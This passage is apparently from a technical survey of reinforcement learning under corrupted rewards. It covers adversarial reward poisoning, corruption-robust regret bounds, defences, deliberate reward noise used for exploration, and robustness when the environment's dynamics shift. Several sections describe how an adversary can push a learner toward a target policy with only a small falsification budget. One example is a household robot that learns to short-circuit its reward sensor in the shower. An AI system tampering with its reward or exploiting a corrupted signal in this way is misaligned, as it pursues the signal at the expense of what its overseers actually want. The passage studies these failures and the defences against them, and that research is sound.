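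An operator therefore can't protect the decision at one level by guarding only that level's costs. Huang and Zhu show that an adversary who can freely set the costs at the highest level can make the agent leave the valve open at the lowest level, whatever the true costs at the other two levels. Whether falsifying costs in a few states gives an adversary this much control depends on the transition dynamics and the discount factor.

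### When no learner can recover

If the falsifications are unlimited, there is no robust region. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that learning the true reward is then impossible. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. No adversary is involved, but the error is as persistent as a stealthy attack because the robot receives the same reward every time it returns to the shower.

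Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the difference between the total true reward the agent collects and the total the best policy would have collected. Their no-free-lunch theorem states that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any agent could incur.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a rule turns true rewards into observed ones. In the second, every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, and the rule changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both.

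Suppose the agent collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, where the best policy would collect $M$ and the worst $m$. In the second world the agent collects $t-G$, and the best policy collects $t-m$. The two regrets are

$$M-G\qquad\text{and}\qquad(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$$

They add up to $M-m$ whatever the agent does, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. The argument applies even to an agent that knows the transition dynamics perfectly, because the dynamics are the same in both worlds. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, it may be in the world where the reward for cakes is false and the shower really is the best place to be.

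The theorem assumes that any true reward function and any rule for corrupting it are possible. Methods that learn from a known noise model drop this assumption, so they don't contradict the theorem. For example, if clean and dirty floors swapped places while the cleaning robot's readings stayed the same, its dust sensor would have to misread clean floors 90% of the time instead of 30%, and dirty floors 70% of the time instead of 10%. A trainer who knows the confusion matrix, or only that both error rates are below one half, can rule that world out.

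### Which information restores learning

Everitt and colleagues show that assuming only a few states give false rewards is not enough by itself to protect a learner. In one construction, the agent can move freely between states, most states are reasonably good, and only two are corrupt. One corrupt state has the highest observed reward but the lowest true reward, and the other has the reverse. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the first state. In the worst case, an agent that knows some rewards may be false and tries to maximise expected true reward does too. With 100 states, its average regret per step approaches 0.99 out of a possible 1.

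The agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the reward it observes there is too high, it has no way to find out. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can also learn about a state from elsewhere. For example, the household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can learn the true reward in finite time if it can observe each state's reward either from a place that is certain to be free of corruption, such as the laboratory that built it, or from more than $2q$ places, where $q$ is the largest number of places that might be corrupt. In the second case, at most $q$ observations are wrong and the correct ones all agree, so the majority is right. If two places might be corrupt, five are enough. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent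 observes each state's reward from only one place, which is enough only when $q$ is zero.

An agent without such checks can still limit the damage by being less single-minded. Everitt and colleagues analyse quantilisation, in which the agent explores every state and then picks one at random from all those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most $q$ of $N$ states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay wherever it likes, a suitable threshold keeps the average regret per step below

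$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

For two corrupt states in 2,000, this is about 0.06. Agents that head for the single most promising state can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

Taking an occasional random action does not give the same protection, because if most actions lead to the corrupt state, most random actions will too. The general version of quantilisation, for agents that can't stay in one place, has to evaluate every possible policy, and Everitt and colleagues describe it as impractical.

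### When only part of the training is corrupt

The shower gives a false reward on every visit. Other researchers assume that most of the training is clean and study how much harm limited corruption can do. Training consists of $T$ attempts, called episodes, and regret is the total true reward that the agent loses over them by not using the best policy from the start. An agent that never improves has regret proportional to $T$. Without corruption, a good learner's regret grows roughly with $\sqrt T$. If the total reward in each episode is at most 1, that is about 1,000 after a million episodes.

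*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantee of this kind that covers both rewards and transitions. In its model, an adversary takes over $C$ of the attempts, and the learner doesn't know $C$ or which attempts are affected.

Standard learners are fragile in this situation because they explore optimistically. They try whichever action could still be the best, and largely abandon an action once the evidence is against it. An adversary who corrupts the earliest attempts can make the best action look bad, and the learner may hardly ever try it again. Lykouris and colleagues therefore run several learners in parallel with different tolerances for corruption, so that the more tolerant ones can correct the mistakes of the less tolerant ones, which learn faster. If we ignore constants and the size of the problem,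 the regret is at most about $(1+C)\sqrt T+C^2$.

In this bound, corruption multiplies the reward ordinarily lost while learning. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) reduced the bound to $\sqrt T+C^2$, although its algorithm requires too much computation to be practical. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) then achieved $\sqrt T+C$ with an efficient algorithm. Its measure of $C$ also counts a slightly altered attempt for less than a completely false one. The table shows the values of the three formulas for a million attempts.

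| Total corruption $C$ | $(1+C)\sqrt T+C^2$ | $\sqrt T+C^2$ | $\sqrt T+C$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11,100 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 11,000 |

("No guarantee" means that the formula exceeds a million, the most that any agent could lose.)

The algorithm of Wei and colleagues does not need to know $C$. It switches between learners designed for different amounts of corruption, and does nearly as well as the one best suited to the data. The result matches a lower bound from 2021 that they cite, so no algorithm can improve on the way regret grows with $C$. Some such limit exists because, if the adversary can make a good policy and a bad one look alike for the first $C$ attempts, no learner can tell them apart until those attempts are over.

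The guarantees are weaker when there are too many states to list in a table. For a class of larger problems with a simple linear structure, the efficient algorithm of Wei and colleagues has a regret of about $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$. With a million attempts and a corruption of 100, this is about 10,000, compared with 1,100 for $\sqrt T+C$. They also have an algorithm that reaches $\sqrt T+C$ for these problems, but it is too slow to be practical.

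Corrupted transitions are much harder to handle than corrupted rewards. Wei and colleagues note that learners can achieve nearly the usual regret even when an adversary picks new rewards for every attempt, as long as the transitions stay fixed. (Those results often measure regret by the adversary's rewards. When Wei and colleagues restate one of them in terms of the true reward, the regret again includes $C$.) If the adversary can also change the transitions in every attempt, then in general no learner can make its regret grow more slowly than $T$.

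Guarantees for learners that tolerate corrupted transitions measure regret in the original environment, so a learner can meet them without being ready for a changed one. It succeeds by not being misled by the altered attempts. For example, a robot might train on a dry ledge that an adversary occasionally makes wet. By this standard, the robot should go on using the ledge as if it were always dry, which is the wrong behavior if the ledge is wet in deployment.

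### Why a small budget can still be enough

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some environments an adversary can make a standard learner follow a bad policy in almost every attempt, while the total falsification becomes a negligible fraction of $T$. The guarantee of $\sqrt T+C$, by contrast, seems to imply that an adversary has to falsify a great deal to do lasting harm.

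The two results count corruption differently. In the charging dock example, an adversary could subtract 0.3 from the reward whenever the robot takes the dry ledge (true return 0.90) instead of the detour (0.73). If the robot tries the ledge 1,000 times in a million attempts and otherwise takes the detour, the adversary has changed the rewards by only 300 in total, while the robot has lost about 170,000 in true return.

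Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count only the 300 falsified rewards, because their adversary sees each action before deciding whether to falsify its reward. Wei and colleagues' adversary has to decide before the agent acts, so they count a falsified ledge reward in every attempt, even when the robot takes the detour, for a total of about 300,000. Their guarantee still holds, but a bound that large gives the robot little protection. To use such a guarantee, a trainer has to know when the adversary decides as well as how many rewards it changes.

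Some environments resist even an adversary who sees the learner's action before falsifying the reward. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test for problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features. The test is whether there are falsified rewards that match the true rewards along the target policy, stay within a size limit, and make every target action look strictly better than its alternatives. If there are, the adversary needs only a small budget, because the learner soon stops taking the actions whose rewards must be falsified. Otherwise, the adversary needs a budget proportional to $T$, even when the learner has no special defences.

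Suppose the robot's observed rewards can't fall below 0, and the adversary wants it to pace forever instead of docking. Pacing has a true reward of 0. The adversary can lower the observed reward for docking only to 0, so docking never looks worse than pacing. The adversary could instead give the robot a false reward for pacing, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as the robot paced.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tried their test on standard reinforcement learning environments that lack this linear structure, after fitting a linear approximation to each one. Environments classified as robust were markedly harder to attack. However, the proof covers only the approximation, so a favourable result doesn't guarantee that the original environment is robust.

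### A defence that reasons about the adversary

An adversary who economises leaves traces. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider one who makes the smallest possible change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead of every alternative by a chosen margin. The agent sees only the falsified rewards. But if it knows how the adversary works, it can figure out which true rewards could have led to them, and choose the policy that does best in the worst of those cases. The candidates form an uncertainty set, a range of rewards against which the agent optimises. (Training against worst-case rewards can also serve other purposes, but here the only purpose is to undo a falsification.)

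In a simple example, an agent has two levers, with a true reward of 1 for the left and 0 for the right. An adversary wants the agent to pull the right lever, so it makes that lever's reward appear 0.1 higher than the left's. The smallest change that does this, measured by straight-line distance, lowers the left reward to 0.45 and raises the right one to 0.55. An undefended agent then pulls the right lever and receives a true reward of 0.

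A defended agent that knows the margin can see that the levers' rewards are exactly 0.1 apart, as they would be after an attack. The true rewards could then be $0.45+x$ on the left and $0.55-x$ on the right, for any $x \ge 0$. Always pulling the right lever could give an arbitrarily low reward, while always pulling the left one guarantees 0.45. Choosing between them with equal probability gives exactly 0.5 for every $x$, which is more than any other policy guarantees. The defence therefore recovers half of the loss.

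In problems with many states, the agent checks which alternatives to the target policy trail it by exactly the margin. The adversary may have made these alternatives look worse than they are. It had no reason to push any alternative beyond the margin, so those that trail by more did not prompt the attack. The agent then maximises the observed reward, subject to one constraint for each suspicious alternative. A computer can solve this problem efficiently. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much true reward as observed reward, so the agent can calculate a minimum for its true performance without seeing a true reward.

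This guarantee concerns the worst case, and the defended policy may still be worse than the adversary's target policy. Banihashem and colleagues give a condition under which the defence provably limits the loss. In the most favourable problems, it limits the loss to about half when the defended policy also scores well on the falsified rewards. They also prove that if the condition fails, the defended policy is worse than the target policy under some possible true rewards.

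In a test on a chain of four states, the adversary's policy had a true score of −0.42, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34, so the defence recovered about 59% of the loss. (The paper's caption attributes the −0.42 to the falsified rewards, apparently by mistake.) The defence also improved the score considerably in problems with nine and eighteen states, as long as the agent assumed a margin at least as large as the real one.

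Choosing that margin is the main practical difficulty. If the agent assumes too small a margin, it finds nothing suspicious and adopts the policy that the adversary wants. If it assumes a large one and there was no attack, it may distrust genuine rewards. For the agent with two levers, rewards of 0.45 and 0.55 might be true, and choosing at random would then reduce its average reward by 0.05 per pull. The agent can't tell from the rewards alone whether they were changed. An adversary who knows about the defence can also pick a larger margin than the agent expects, although this requires bigger changes to the rewards.

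The defence also relies on finding exact gaps. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the rewards after the attack, the agent missed some of the suspicious alternatives and its score fell, though it still scored higher than an undefended agent. Looking for approximate gaps helped, but when there is no noise it can lead the agent to flag alternatives the attack did not affect. The agent also needs the transition probabilities to calculate the gaps, and Banihashem and colleagues supply these without error. If the real dynamics were different, the calculated gaps would be wrong even with noiseless rewards, and the guaranteed minimum would no longer apply.

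## Does adding noise to a correct reward help?

Noise makes a correct reward less accurate, but it may still help the agent learn. An agent learns about an action only by trying it, so if it always picks the action with the highest estimated value, it may never discover that another one is better. Exploration means trying uncertain actions to learn about them.

The usual remedy is to let the agent occasionally take a random action. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this fails. A boat starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Every move takes it down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of $1$, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$, and the boat reaches it only by going right every time. Each move to the right gives a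 reward of $-0.01/N$.

A boat that moves at random has one chance in $2^N$ of reaching the chest in any attempt. With 50 rows, it needs about $10^{15}$ attempts on average. The paper's figure, over a quintillion, is about a thousand times too high. Learning from rewards doesn't help, because the agent learns from its early attempts only that moving right reduces its reward.

### Randomised value functions

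*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband et al., 2014) proposed randomised least-squares value iteration, which adds randomness to the agent's stored rewards instead of its actions. The agent stores every transition with its correct reward. Before each episode, it copies this data and adds normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance $v$ to each reward in the copy. It then refits its Q-values to the noisy copy and, at each step of the episode, takes the action with the highest Q-value. The refit also pulls the Q-values towards randomly drawn starting values, so actions that the agent has never tried get random estimates too.

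The noise has the most effect where the agent has the least data. After the agent has taken an action $n$ times, the noise in its estimate has a variance of about $v/n$. Suppose the robot on its way to the charging dock treats each route as a single action, and $v$ is 1. It has taken the dry ledge 10,000 times and has an accurate estimate of its return, 0.90. It has taken the detour once, for a return of 0.73. The noise then makes the detour look better in about 43% of episodes. This falls to about 5% after 100 trips along the detour and to less than one in a million after 1,000, whereas an agent that takes random actions at a fixed rate would keep trying the detour forever.

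Refitting also carries the noise back to earlier states, since the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it. Before the boat has reached the chest, its random estimates are optimistic about half the time. In those episodes, it goes right wherever it has learned how to. Osband and colleagues calculate that it finds the best policy within $2N$ episodes on average, or 100 for a grid with 50 rows.

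The noise also has a statistical justification. In linear regression with normally distributed errors, fitting a line to data with suitable noise added is equivalent to drawing a line at random according to how probable each line is given the data. The agent similarly picks, in effect, a plausible set of Q-values and acts on it for one episode. With more than one time step, the method only approximates such a random draw.

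For problems small enough for a table, Osband and colleagues prove a bound on regret. With $H$ steps per episode, $X$ possible states at each step, $A$ actions and $L$ episodes, the regret is at most about

$$H^2\sqrt{XAL}$$

if we ignore constants and logarithms. Random actions can't achieve a bound of this kind, as the boat shows. The result is an average over environments drawn from a particular probability distribution. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) proves a bound that holds for every environment with a finite table. Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2019), in *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, extend the approach to large state spaces whose transition dynamics have a simple linear structure.

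An average over many environments doesn't guarantee robustness, because the agent starts from nothing in each one and the dynamics stay fixed while it learns. It also doesn't need to learn those dynamics in full. Osband and colleagues point out that the number of episodes it needs to behave nearly optimally grows in proportion to $X$, while the number of samples needed to estimate all the transition probabilities grows with $X^2$.

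### Noise in deep reinforcement learning

Refitting a large neural network before every episode would take too long, so Osband and colleagues suggest training several networks in parallel, each with its own fixed noise on the stored rewards, and picking one at random for each episode. Later researchers tried the simpler approach of adding noise to a single agent's rewards.

In *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (Aenugu, 2020), agents received a small random bonus on about half of all steps. They did better than agents without the bonuses in 23 of 47 Atari games when trained with the PPO algorithm, and in 16 of 33 when trained with another algorithm, ACKTR. Both counts are slightly under half, about what one would expect if the bonuses made no difference, although Aenugu presents them as considerable evidence for random bonuses. Scores did improve markedly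 in some games, such as Frostbite and Alien.

The bonuses were also never negative, so they raised the average reward per step. Adding a positive constant to the reward encourages the agent to prolong an attempt, as false arrivals at the charging dock did, and in many games staying alive longer also raises the score. Some of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with exploration.

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* by using noise that averages zero. To every reward, they add a random number from a normal distribution whose standard deviation starts at 1 and falls linearly to zero over the first 30% of training. After that, the agent learns from the correct reward alone. Such noise makes the agent's updates erratic, which is a drawback when the noise comes from a faulty sensor, but they add it deliberately to push the policy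 in directions it would not otherwise have taken.

This method was combined with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and already favours varied actions. Each reward gets fresh noise in PPO, while each stored reward in SAC keeps the same random number, scaled down as training goes on.

The tests covered nine tasks for simulated robots. Three involved walking, running or standing up, three involved moving a block with a robot arm, and three involved turning an object in a robot hand. Each task had a sparse version, which gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and a dense version, which also rewards partial progress. The table shows some of the average scores from 100 test runs of the trained agents. The last column gives the best score among four rival exploration methods. Three of these give bonuses that depend on how new a state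 seems, and the fourth, NoisyNet, adds noise to the weights of the neural network.

| Task | PPO | PPO with reward noise | SAC | SAC with reward noise | Best rival method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a block, sparse | 0.4 | 45.4 | 11.0 | 48.5 | 52.1 |
| Turn an egg, sparse | 0.9 | 79.3 | 0.6 | 74.2 | 84.5 |
| Four-legged walking, dense | 187.2 | 713.1 | 441.8 | 637.9 | 672.3 |
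| Two-legged running, dense | 297.7 | 487.3 | 291.4 | 583.3 | 502.2 |
| Turn a block, dense | 64.6 | 82.0 | 56.0 | 80.0 | 95.7 |

In all nine dense tasks, PPO and SAC both scored higher with reward noise than without it, and in four of those tasks one of the two noisy versions scored highest of all the methods. Noise helped most in sparse tasks, where plain PPO and SAC often learned almost nothing. Agents usually learned faster with methods that reward novelty than with reward noise, but those methods need extra networks or calculations, while adding noise takes almost no extra computation.

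Another experiment used MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car gets a reward of 1 for reaching the top and a small penalty for using its engine. Plain SAC soon learned to leave the engine off, because it had never reached the top and had received only penalties. With reward noise, the car visited more of the valley, found the top and learned to drive there.

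Most of the error margins that Ma and colleagues report for these results are exactly zero, and a few are infinite, so they give little idea of how much the scores vary. Ma and colleagues also describe the method as insensitive to the amount of noise, but PPO scored 5.0, 17.8 and 9.7 on the sparse version of the block-sliding task with initial noise variances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They acknowledge that the method struggles when rewards are extremely rare or tasks are extremely long.

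The paper's mathematical argument is weaker than its experiments. The paper shows that noisy rewards make a network's Q-values vary more, and concludes that the agent's behaviour must vary more too. This doesn't follow, because noise that raised the Q-values of all actions in one state by the same amount would make the Q-values vary more between states without changing the agent's choices.

### Random payoffs in games

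Sometimes an agent needs a different reward for a whole training run rather than fresh noise at every step. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which learners settle on a safe strategy even though a better one exists.

Their simplest example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. Each gets 4 if both choose the stag and 1 if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose the hare gets 3 and the other loses 10. When both make the same choice, neither can gain by switching alone.

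Suppose one hunter expects the other to choose the stag with probability $p$. The stag is the better choice only if

$$4p-10(1-p)>3p+(1-p)$$

which requires $p$ to be above 11/12. Learners that start with random policies rarely trust each other that much, so they usually drift towards the hare. A theorem by Tang and colleagues puts the chance of reaching the stag at no more than about 16% with these payoffs. If the lone stag hunter loses 100 instead of 10, the limit is about 2%.

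Tang and colleagues therefore replace the four payoffs with random numbers between −1 and 1, train a pair of agents on the new game, and repeat this $N$ times. They then score every pair in the original game and keep the best. In some of the random games, hunting the stag is easy to learn, and once a pair has learned it, neither agent gains by switching when the original payoffs return. The probability that at least one pair learns to hunt the stag is at least $1-0.6^N$, or 99.4% for ten random games. If ten pairs were instead trained from scratch on the original game with the loss of 100, the probability that at least one would learn it is at most 18%.

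For more complicated games, Tang and colleagues randomise how much each event, such as catching an opponent or reaching a target, counts towards the reward. They leave the states and the transition dynamics unchanged. They then choose the best pair and continue training it with the original reward. They report that this method found cooperative strategies in two grid games and in the online game Agar.io, where standard exploration methods did not.

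The random games also produce agents with different strategies. Tang and colleagues train one more agent against them. This agent meets a randomly chosen opponent in each episode and has to work out from the opponent's behaviour whether to cooperate or compete.

The opponent is part of this agent's environment, because the next state depends on what the opponent does. Training against different opponents therefore varies the dynamics. Perturbed rewards only helped to create those opponents. The agent itself learns from the correct reward, and it learns to adapt because the opponents vary. The procedure does not prepare it for an opponent unlike any it trained against, or for a game with different rules.

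### Why corrected rewards sometimes beat clean ones

Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on surrogate rewards sometimes learned faster than agents trained on the true rewards. They conjecture that adding noise and then removing its bias "introduces implicit exploration". The effect appeared in CartPole when the noise was slight. The CartPole results average ten training runs and the Atari results average three, so chance is a less convincing explanation for the effect in CartPole.

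The conjecture is plausible, because a corrected reward is in effect the true reward plus noise. In CartPole, if noise flips 10% of the rewards, the corrected reward is +1.25 nine times out of ten and −1.25 otherwise. Its mean is 1, the true reward, and its standard deviation is 0.75. Ma and colleagues add similar noise on purpose, but theirs fades during training.

Wang and colleagues also use the conjecture to explain why estimated error rates sometimes worked better than the true ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the estimated rates gave the higher score in only 6 of 15 cases across five Atari games and three noise levels.

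A direct test would compare agents trained on clean rewards, corrected noisy rewards, and clean rewards with zero-mean noise of the same size. If exploration explains the effect, both noisy groups should visit more states than the clean group before they overtake it. Their advantage should also disappear when all three groups learn from the same recorded experience, since none can then choose what to try. If it remained, the noise would be helping in some other way, perhaps by preventing the network from fitting its early data too closely.

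Wang and colleagues did not report such a test. Ma and colleagues come closest, since they compare clean rewards with noisy ones and record where the car goes in MountainCar. But they do not include corrected rewards or learning from recorded experience, so this evidence does not settle the conjecture.

### Wider coverage of the same environment

Ma and colleagues, Aenugu, and Wang and colleagues all tested their agents on the same tasks used for training. The regret bounds also compare an agent with the best policy for the environment it is learning in. The evidence therefore supports the claim that added reward noise can help an agent find a good policy for its training environment that it would otherwise miss, especially when rewards are rare.

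Wider coverage could help with some changes. If someone blocks the ledge to the charging dock, a robot that has often tried the detour already has a good estimate of the detour's value, unlike one that settled on the ledge after a few attempts. Added noise might also prepare an agent for being pushed off its usual path, if it visited the neighbouring states in training and has retained what it learned there.

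A robot trained on a dry ledge never slips, however much noise the trainer adds to the reward. Once the noise fades, the robot returns to the route that is best when the ledge is dry. To find out whether wider coverage helps, a trainer would have to train robots with and without reward noise and compare them on a wet ledge. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Aenugu made such a comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether the noise gives any protection.

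## Why can a policy that copes with bad rewards still fail when the environment changes?

Until someone runs that comparison, the case against relying on perturbed rewards rests on three arguments. Perfectly correcting the rewards gives the agent the policy it would have learned from clean rewards, weaknesses included. All the agent's data come from one set of transition dynamics, so they don't show what would happen under another. And changing a reward affects the agent only in proportion to how often it reaches the outcome with that reward during training.

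### What a perfect correction gives back

Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning on surrogate rewards converges to the same Q-values as Q-learning on true rewards. An agent trained on surrogate rewards therefore makes the same mistakes in a changed environment as one trained on true rewards.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive over a steep ramp or take a longer route around it. (The example and its numbers are our own.) A delivery over the ramp earns 10, tipping over on the ramp earns −50, and the long route always earns 6. In training, the robot gets over the ramp 95% of the time, so the ramp is worth

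$$0.95\times10-0.05\times50=7.0$$

and the robot learns to use it. A noisy reward sensor doesn't change this. At any error rate that the agent can correct, its surrogate rewards average 7.0 for the ramp and 6 for the long route.

In deployment the ramp is wet, and the robot gets over it only 90% of the time. With a success rate of $p$, the ramp is worth $60p-50$, so it is now worth 4. The alternative is worth 6, so the robot loses 2 per trip by continuing to use the ramp, which is the better choice only if $p$ is above 0.933. After a million training trips, the robot has an estimate of the success rate on the dry ramp with a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points, but no estimate for the wet ramp.

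Corrected rewards are exactly equivalent to clean ones only when training is unlimited and the Q-values are stored in a finite table. A neural network trained on corrected rewards may learn a different policy from one trained on clean rewards. That policy could happen to cope better or worse with a wet ramp, but the correction doesn't make the better outcome more likely.

### States that training never reaches

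The robot at least tips over sometimes in training, but deployment may also lead to states that the agent has never seen. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) study agents that practise only in the training environment but need a policy that does well under the worst dynamics in an uncertainty set. Their set contains all dynamics that redirect at most a share $\rho$ of the transition probability for each state and action. They prove that, over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, every learning algorithm has a regret of at least the order of $\rho HK$ in some of these problems. In those problems, the average regret per episode stays at least of order $\rho H$, however long the agent practises.

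Suppose a robot that slides off the wet ramp lands in a yard with two gates, only one of which leads to the customer. If the robot never lands in the yard during training, its experience is the same whichever gate is the right one. So whatever rule it uses to pick a gate, there is a version of the yard in which it picks the wrong one at least half the time.

Earlier researchers showed that agents can solve such problems efficiently if they can sample the outcome of any action in any state, including states they couldn't reach on their own. The obstacle is therefore missing data, which a better algorithm can't supply.

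Lu and colleagues' theorem is about agents that receive correct rewards. By our reasoning, it also covers agents trained on noisy rewards or with added reward noise, because an agent with correct rewards could add the noise itself. If noise made these problems solvable, an algorithm could solve them by first adding noise, but the theorem shows that no algorithm can solve them. This reasoning doesn't apply if whoever chooses the perturbation already knows something about the deployment environment.

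A milder form of the same problem arises when training reaches some states only rarely. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, point out that an agent can handle such states badly with little effect on its return in training. If the deployment dynamics often lead to those states, the agent has to make important decisions with very little experience. They measure the problem with a ratio, roughly how much more often the agent could visit a state in deployment than in training. If this ratio has no upper limit, learning can take exponentially many episodes. In their simulations, the learned policies got worse as the ratio rose.

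He and colleagues also show that learning is feasible if the training environment leads the agent to all the relevant states often enough. Lu and colleagues show that it is feasible if the worst state has a value of zero, for example because the agent can earn nothing there and can't leave. An agent that knows this can work out the worst case from its training data, without visiting that state, by moving a share $\rho$ of the probability from the best next states to one worth zero. However, both papers' algorithms plan for changed dynamics, which reward correction doesn't do.

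### Imitating new dynamics with a penalty

A trainer who knows that the ramp will be wet can pass this knowledge on through the reward. Lowering the reward for tipping over by 60, from −50 to −110, makes the ramp worth

$$0.95\times10-0.05\times110=4.0$$

which is exactly its value when wet. The robot learns to take the long route without ever having driven on a wet ramp.

In general, if the trainer changes the reward for reaching state $s'$ by $\delta$, the immediate effect on the Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

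$$T(s'|s,a)\,\delta$$

where $T$ gives the transition probabilities in training. The rarer the outcome, the larger the penalty has to be. The table shows the penalty that would bring the ramp's value down to 4.0 if the robot tipped over less often in training.

| Failure rate in training | Value of the ramp in training | Penalty needed | Average number of trips per failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
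| 5% | 7.00 | 60 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.40 | 540 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 5,940 | 1,000 |
| 0% | 10.00 | no penalty is enough | no failures |

A large penalty on a rare outcome is also unreliable. If a robot tips over on 0.1% of its ramp crossings, it has about a 61% chance of making 500 crossings without tipping over, and the penalty then has no effect.

If the robot never fails in training, the trainer can still subtract 6 from the reward for a successful crossing, which also lowers the ramp's value to 4.0. But this only changes which route the robot prefers. It can't teach the robot to steer out of a skid, because the robot has never skidded.

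The trainer also has to know the success rate on the wet ramp to choose the right penalty. If the ramp stays dry, the penalty makes the robot take the long route, which yields 6 per trip instead of the ramp's 7. Reward noise that averages zero doesn't change the ramp's average value of 7.0. Theorems about policy regularisation determine whether worst-case rewards could have the same effect as the penalty when the trainer doesn't know the success rate.

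### Learning the penalty from the deployment environment

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the missing knowledge from a small amount of experience in the deployment environment. Their method, called DARC, adds a correction to each reward in training:

$$\Delta r=\log T_{\text{deploy}}(s'|s,a)-\log T_{\text{train}}(s'|s,a)$$

The correction is negative for transitions that are more likely in training than in deployment, so the agent learns not to rely on them. DARC estimates the correction by training two classifiers to predict which environment a transition came from. One receives the state, the action and the next state, and the other receives only the state and the action. Comparing their predictions separates a difference in dynamics from a difference in how often the agent visited each state.

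Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on four tasks. In three, a simulated robot had a joint that was disabled only in deployment, and in the fourth, an obstacle was present only in deployment. Agents trained without DARC's correction did considerably worse in deployment than agents trained there directly. With the correction, agents matched or beat the directly trained ones on three of the four tasks, using a fifth to a tenth as much experience from deployment.

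When a robot arm was trained for 100,000 steps without the correction, $\Delta r$ fell steadily. This suggests that the agent was relying more and more on the joint that would later stop working, so further training was making the policy less suitable for deployment.

The method assumes that every transition possible in deployment is also possible in training. The obstacle task breaks this assumption because the robot can bounce off the obstacle only in deployment. DARC still succeeded, probably because the robot only had to avoid the obstacle and didn't need to know what to do after hitting it. *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support* (2024) deals with missing transitions by first modifying the training dynamics to cover the deployment transitions better, then correcting the rewards.

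By our calculation, DARC's correction would hardly affect the robot's choice between the ramp and the long route. It subtracts 0.05 from the reward for a success and adds 0.69 to the reward for a failure, because failures are more common on the wet ramp. The ramp's average value falls only from 7.00 to 6.98. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) explains that this type of correction makes the agent's training experience resemble the best trajectories in deployment. Trips over the ramp look much the same in both environments, so there is little to correct, even though the extra failures are expensive. (Eysenbach and colleagues prove that DARC finds a nearly optimal policy under certain conditions, but their margin of error is proportional to the largest possible return, so a loss of 2 per trip doesn't contradict the proof.)

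### How much a small change in dynamics can cost

The simulation lemma, a standard result from research on learned models of environments, compares errors in rewards with errors in dynamics. It limits how much the value of a fixed policy can differ between two environments with the same states, actions and discount factor. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, with rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

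$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in the average reward for any state. The dynamics error $\epsilon_T$ is the largest L1 distance between the two environments' probabilities for the next state, which is the sum of the absolute differences. For example, moving 0.5% of the probability from one next state to another gives an L1 distance of 0.01, because one probability falls by 0.005 and the other rises by 0.005. (A proof in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses the same bound with the same constants.)

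With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. A reward error of 0.01 then changes the policy's value by at most 1, compared with at most 49.5 for a dynamics error of 0.01.

The limits differ so much because a reward error affects one step, while a wrong transition can affect every later step. At worst, an agent that lands in the wrong state loses all its future reward. This can happen at any step, so the dynamics term contains the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that reward errors are less severe than dynamics errors.

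The figure of 49.5 is too pessimistic, though. The standard proof lets the agent go wrong afresh at every step, even if it has already lost everything. Lobel and Parr correct for this and get a bound of

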